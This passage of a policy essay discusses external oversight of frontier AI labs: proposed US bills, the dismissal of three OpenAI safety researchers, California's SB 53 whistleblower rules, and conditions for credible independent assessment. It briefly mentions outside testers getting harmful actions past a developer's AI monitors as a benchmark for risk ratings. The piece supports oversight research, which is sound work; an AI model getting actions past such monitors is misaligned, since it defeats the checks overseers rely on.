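In the United States, three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of them is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

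Governments would also have to decide who examines the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on one developer's blueprint for regulation, pointed out that there are only about five frontier laboratories. It argued that a government team could examine them faster and more independently than a private assessment industry built from scratch. It also thought that liability for severe harm would give the other duties their force, but that the blueprint hardly explained how this would work.

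### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors need employees who will tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

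The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When the pilot's terms came out in November, Korbak called the original promise "an awkward overpromise".

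Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule by telling METR something it needed to know. A company is entitled to keep secrets, and a researcher who ignored its rules could expose information that helps attackers. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. OpenAI could have limited the damage by asking someone independent to review the evidence and publish a conclusion.

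California's whistleblower law, SB 53, might not have helped. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. METR is a private organisation and is not one of these recipients, so the law does not clearly protect an employee who tells METR about a problem.

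### Conditions for a credible check

A check can support a claim only if the claim could have failed it. Anthropic's "low" rating is hard to check because the company has not given a probability for it or said what result would change it. A developer could state in advance, for example, that it will raise its rating if outside testers get more than a certain share of harmful actions past its monitors.

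The assessor also shouldn't depend on the company for money or future access. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors and says that payment never depends on the result. These are good practices, but every assessor still needs the company's permission to assess its systems again.

Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, provide strong evidence that this dependence matters. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they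 audited cut pollution. AI has far fewer qualified assessors, and misalignment is much harder to measure than pollution, but developers could still pay into a common fund and a regulator could choose each developer's assessor.

Assessors also need to be able to choose which records they read, examine internal models and talk to staff in private. Companies will always have some secrets worth protecting, so an outsider should read the unredacted evidence and report whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion. METR can partly do this now because it sees the evidence before Anthropic redacts it. A government reader with legal powers could do it without Anthropic's permission. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies, for five years, of the documents it makes them produce, which would help later investigations.

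Ideally, a check comes before the decision it is supposed to inform. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report in May. Its November review covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. To catch a dangerous model before anyone relies on it, assessors would have to examine it during training, and someone would need the power to delay its use until they finished.
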